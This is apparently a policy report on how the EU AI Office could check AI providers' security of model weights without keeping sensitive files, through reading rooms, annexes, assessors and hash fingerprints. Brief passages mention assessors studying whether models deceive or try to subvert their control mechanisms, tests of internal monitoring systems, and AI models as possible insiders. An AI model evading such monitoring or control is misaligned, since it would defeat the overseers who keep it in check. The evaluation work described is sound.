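After the breach at the OCC, some American banks stopped sending it files electronically, but they could still show examiners documents at the banks' own offices. AI providers could similarly let AI Office officials read security details on the providers' premises. A spy who breaks into the Commission can take only what it has stored, so officials reduce the risk when they read details without keeping a record of them.

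### Access and copies

Measure 7.7 of the Code of Practice requires a signatory to give the Office "access" to its Model Report. A company could argue that it complies if it lets officials read the Report on a screen it controls, without giving them the file.

The wording leaves room for view-only access, but the Office has to work with the Report, for example by comparing it with last year's version. Access would therefore have to be long and repeatable to count, and one hour in front of a screen would not be enough. Even then, the company would be going against the Commission's guidelines, which tell providers to send Model Reports through EU SEND. The Office could change that instruction without amending the Code or the AI Act.

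It is harder to answer a formal request for information by showing officials a document instead of handing it over. Under Article 91 of the Act, the provider is expected to supply what the request specifies, and one that offered only a viewing could face a fine. But the Commission writes the request, and it could accept an inspection for the most sensitive items. Article 78 gives it a legal reason to do so, because it limits requests to what is "strictly necessary", and officials who can settle a question by reading a document arguably don't need to keep a copy.

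The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 also gives some support to temporary access. Under Article 14, the Commission sets the "methods and duration" when a provider shares information in real time, which could plausibly include a supervised screen session. In an evaluation, officials can also look at the provider's systems directly, on conditions set by the Commission.

Officials who only look at a provider's security details can still create a copy of them by taking notes. If an official writes down that four servers at the second site run old firmware, the notebook contains information a thief would want.

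### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

Arms-control inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, which requires knowing how their plants are designed. Its model safeguards agreement, published in 1972, lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can examine it there and readily do so again.

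The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires inspectors to ask for as little information as they need. One member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. The host may then remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. Nobody requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the rules for them are largely untested.

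The nuclear rule is the better precedent for the AI Office, because it lets inspectors read a document without keeping it. But nuclear inspectors mostly check quantities, such as whether a plant has as much plutonium as it declared. The Office has to judge whether a company's security is "adequate", which takes more context and probably more reading.

### A short report with an annex at the provider

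A provider could send the Office a description of how its defences work and keep the details in an annex on its own systems. For example, it could tell the Office that two people must approve each decryption but name them only in the annex. Someone who stole the description from the Office would learn the design but would have to break into the company to get the annex, and an intruder who could do that would have less need of it.

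Anthropic did something similar with its August 2026 report on the risks of its models. It published a redacted version and shared a private one with METR, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Only someone with both versions can make that judgement, so the Office would have to read the annex at least occasionally or rely on the company's own summary.

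A company could adopt this arrangement now, because the Code does not require such details in the Model Report, though the report must include planned security measures. The Office could still formally request the annex at any time, and the company could not refuse just because it had kept the annex separate.

### A reading room

Officials could read the full document at the company's offices, on a company computer. Outside assessors of AI companies already work this way. Anthropic gave METR's staff equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

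A remote session would save officials a flight to California, but it would be less secure, because a hacker who controlled an official's laptop could record every page it displayed. If the company has a Brussels office, a terminal there would be a reasonable compromise.

An official can learn more from a visit than from the document alone. The official can ask an engineer why an alarm is disabled, or ask to see it triggered. But the official cannot search the document a month later, or show a difficult passage to a specialist who was not there.

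The officials would also need strict habits. METR (2026) trains its staff to avoid small slips, such as putting sensitive information in the title of a calendar event or holding a confidential discussion in a room with thin walls. Even confirming that one has *not* seen something can give information away. If an official's calendar read "Alder: unpatched key servers" (Alder is an invented provider), a hacker who got into the official's ordinary email account could learn about the weakness without seeing the notes. It would be safer to leave the notes in the room and take away a signed page that records what the official examined and whether it was satisfactory.

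### An isolated system at the Commission

The Commission could instead keep the full document on computers with no internet connection, let perhaps ten cleared people read it, and delete it on a fixed date. A thief would need an insider or an infected drive, but a successful theft could take several providers' files at once.

This arrangement allows the best verification while the file exists, because officials could search the file, compare it with earlier versions and consult any colleague with clearance. The law already allows the arrangement, and the rules for EU classified information offer a model for running it. The main obstacles are money and the wait for clearances.

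Isolation also depends on people storing files in the right place. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets researchers see only the models they are working on. But METR (2026) disclosed that in May 2026 a database meant for non-sensitive data turned out to contain some sensitive model data. A bug had made the database reachable from the internet. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes no attacker found it.

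The Commission could make the same mistake if a provider sent a file through EU SEND and someone left a copy in an ordinary folder. The file should go directly to the isolated system, for example on an encrypted drive.

### An independent assessor

An assessor could examine everything at the company and give the Office only the conclusions. Someone who stole those conclusions might learn that Alder's defences meet its Security Goal except for one weakness, which Alder will fix by March, but they wouldn't learn what the weakness is.

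Companies already use this arrangement for ordinary computer security. Under SOC 2, an American auditing standard, an auditor examines a company's controls and reports to its customers. A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months. METR has a Type I certification. The Office would want at least the equivalent of a Type II report, and preferably a simulated attack as well.

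AI companies began to give safety assessors similar access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six METR employees take part and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information.

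The early results are mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and explain how far they depended on redacted material. In an accompanying review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is fairly good evidence that an assessor can publicly disagree with a company without revealing the details. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and so would the Office.

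OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce take part in the programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

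In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that the assessors have narrow access and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

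The AI Office should not accept a rule like that for a security assessment. If an engineer tells the assessor that nobody watches the alarms at night, the Office needs to know, even if the company won't confirm it. The Office would also have to reject terms like those of an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing anything.

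### What the AI assessors examine

These assessors mostly study whether AI models misbehave, not whether a thief could steal them. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside the models.

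METR's proposals have a similar focus. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers alignment, control of a company's internal AI agents and the use of AI to speed up AI research. Neither METR nor OpenAI's other assessors have announced a study of how well a company protects its weights from outside thieves.

METR's tests of monitoring systems come closest. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. These tests concern AI agents already working inside the company. They are relevant to a Security Goal because the Code counts AI models as possible insiders, but they do not show whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

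The Office could use the same format but hire different people. A firm that tests banks' networks is probably better qualified to judge an AI company's login system than a group that studies deceptive models, though the firm might need help from AI specialists on how the company stores and runs its model weights.

The Commission can already appoint such a firm to carry out an evaluation, under the secrecy duties that apply to all its experts. A provider could also commission an assessor itself, but the assessor's findings would not replace the security description in the provider's Model Report. The Code also calls for any available outside security review, so a provider that wanted to keep the details from the Office would need the Office's agreement that the assessor write up only the conclusions and leave the working papers at the company.

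Independence could be hard to achieve in a field with so few specialists. METR, for example, has worked with several leading providers and gives the AI Office technical assistance. It takes no payment from companies for its assessments but accepts access to their models and free computing credits. The Commission would consider these ties when judging METR's independence, but they would not automatically disqualify it.

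### The assessor as a target

An assessor who knows several companies' weaknesses is worth attacking. In March 2026 someone stole a METR researcher's key to public AI models and used credits worth about $600,000 over three weeks, according to METR. The thief got in through an app the researcher had built with AI. The app had silently stopped requiring users to log in. In May other attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. They seemed to want money, and perhaps access to the most advanced models. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information. It has since hired a head of security.

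States have also targeted inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the headquarters of the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. The officers had equipment in the boot of their car for hacking the inspectorate's Wi-Fi.

The risk is much smaller if the assessor works only on the company's computers and takes no records of the details away. A thief who broke into the assessor's office would find little more than the conclusions. The assessor's staff would still remember what they had seen, so a spy could try to recruit one of them. Using a different team for each company would limit what any one recruit could give away.

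### A fingerprint of the full document

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, lets the Office check that a document has not changed without keeping the document. It could work like this:

1. The company finishes the full description of its defences and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256. The result is always 64 characters long, whether the file has one page or a thousand.
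3. It sends those characters to the Office with an electronic signature and a date, and keeps the file.
4. Months later, an official visits the company and runs the file through the same formula.
5. If the two results match, the file is the same one. If a single comma has changed, they will not match.

The formula gives even similar files unrelated fingerprints. The SHA-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint alone. The random number also makes it impractical for a thief to identify a short text by guessing it and checking whether the fingerprint matches.

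A dishonest company might try to prepare a candid version and a flattering version with the same fingerprint. With SHA-256, this would take about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts, or about ten trillion years on a computer that made a billion billion attempts a second. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably do not change this, because they do not affect the new post-quantum standards, one of which relies on the same kind of formula as SHA-256.

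The official has to calculate the second fingerprint on a trustworthy machine, because a rigged computer could display the expected answer. The company may not want an official's device near its most sensitive file. Britain and Norway faced the same problem when they developed a device to check nuclear warheads. The device measures radiation but shows only a red or green light, so both the host and the inspectors have to trust what is inside it. The AI problem is easier because the formula is public and both sides could inspect a simple offline computer before using it.

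The company could also fingerprint each page separately, using a different random number for each, and then fingerprint the list of results. The Office would keep only the fingerprint of the list. To check page 12, the official would need that page, its random number and the list, without seeing any other page.

A fingerprint is like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened the container, but a seal does not show what is inside. Likewise, a matching fingerprint does not show that the document is true or complete. A company can volunteer a fingerprint now, but only in addition to its Model Report, because the fingerprint's 64 random-looking characters do not describe anything.

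### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What a thief could take from the Commission | What the Office could verify | Whether the law allows it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report, with an annex at the provider | The design of the defences | Whether the design is sound, and more if officials read the annex | Yes, but the Office can demand the annex |
| Reading room | Any notes that officials take away | The full document and perhaps the controls themselves, during the visit | Yes in an evaluation; otherwise the Office would have to accept it |
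| Isolated Commission system | Everything, but only after a much harder break-in | The full document, until deletion | Yes |
| Independent assessor | The conclusions | Whatever the assessor can establish, if the Office trusts the assessor | Yes in an evaluation, but not as a substitute for the Model Report |
| Fingerprint | Nothing useful | That the document has not changed | Yes, as an addition |

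For most companies, the best choice is probably to combine a short report in Brussels with a fingerprinted annex at the company and a reading room for officials. The company would then risk much less by writing a candid annex, and the Office could still check the details. An assessor would help most where the Office lacks the expertise to judge what it sees. The isolated system suits the few documents that officials need to consult repeatedly.

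### Proving an infringement

A regulator that keeps few records may struggle to prove later what its officials saw. Suppose an official reads in Alder's annex that a contractor can copy the weights without approval. If the Commission tries to fine Alder two years later, Alder can insist that the official misread the page, and the official's memory will be weak evidence against a company with good lawyers.

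The Commission could avoid this by collecting the page once it suspects an infringement. It would then hold one page about one problem instead of the whole annex, and the fingerprint would show whether Alder had handed over the same page the official saw. Alder would have to promise to keep the annex for as long as the Commission could bring a case, which may be ten years. If Alder claimed to have lost the annex, the Commission could not prove what the page said, but it might be able to fine Alder for failing to comply with the request.

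The Commission should also make the reading session part of a formal request. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for a misleading remark during the session.

### Staged evidence

A company that keeps its own evidence can arrange it for visitors. It might show officials a cleaned-up annex while its engineers work from a different one, or turn on an alarm system the day before the visit. The remedy is to compare the annex with the real systems. Sending the annex to Brussels would not solve the problem, because a company can send a false document too.

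Officials can check a random sample instead of everything. Suppose Alder's register lists 1,000 devices that hold weights, and 5% of the entries are wrong. If an official picks 50 entries at random and asks to see those devices, the chance of finding at least one error is about 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With 20 entries, it is 64%. Chemical weapons inspectors can use a similar method in challenge inspections, choosing at random which buildings or containers to examine when the host will not open them all.

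The fingerprint makes this test harder to cheat on. If Alder fingerprints each line of the register before the official chooses, it cannot correct the chosen lines afterwards. The official checks the devices, records how many entries were wrong and leaves the register with Alder. A thief who later broke into the Commission would learn the error rate but not where the weights are.

Random checks cover only the devices listed in the register. If an engineer has left a copy of the weights on a forgotten server that isn't listed, no sample will include that server. Officials or an assessor would have to search the network for it, or hear about it from someone who works for the provider.
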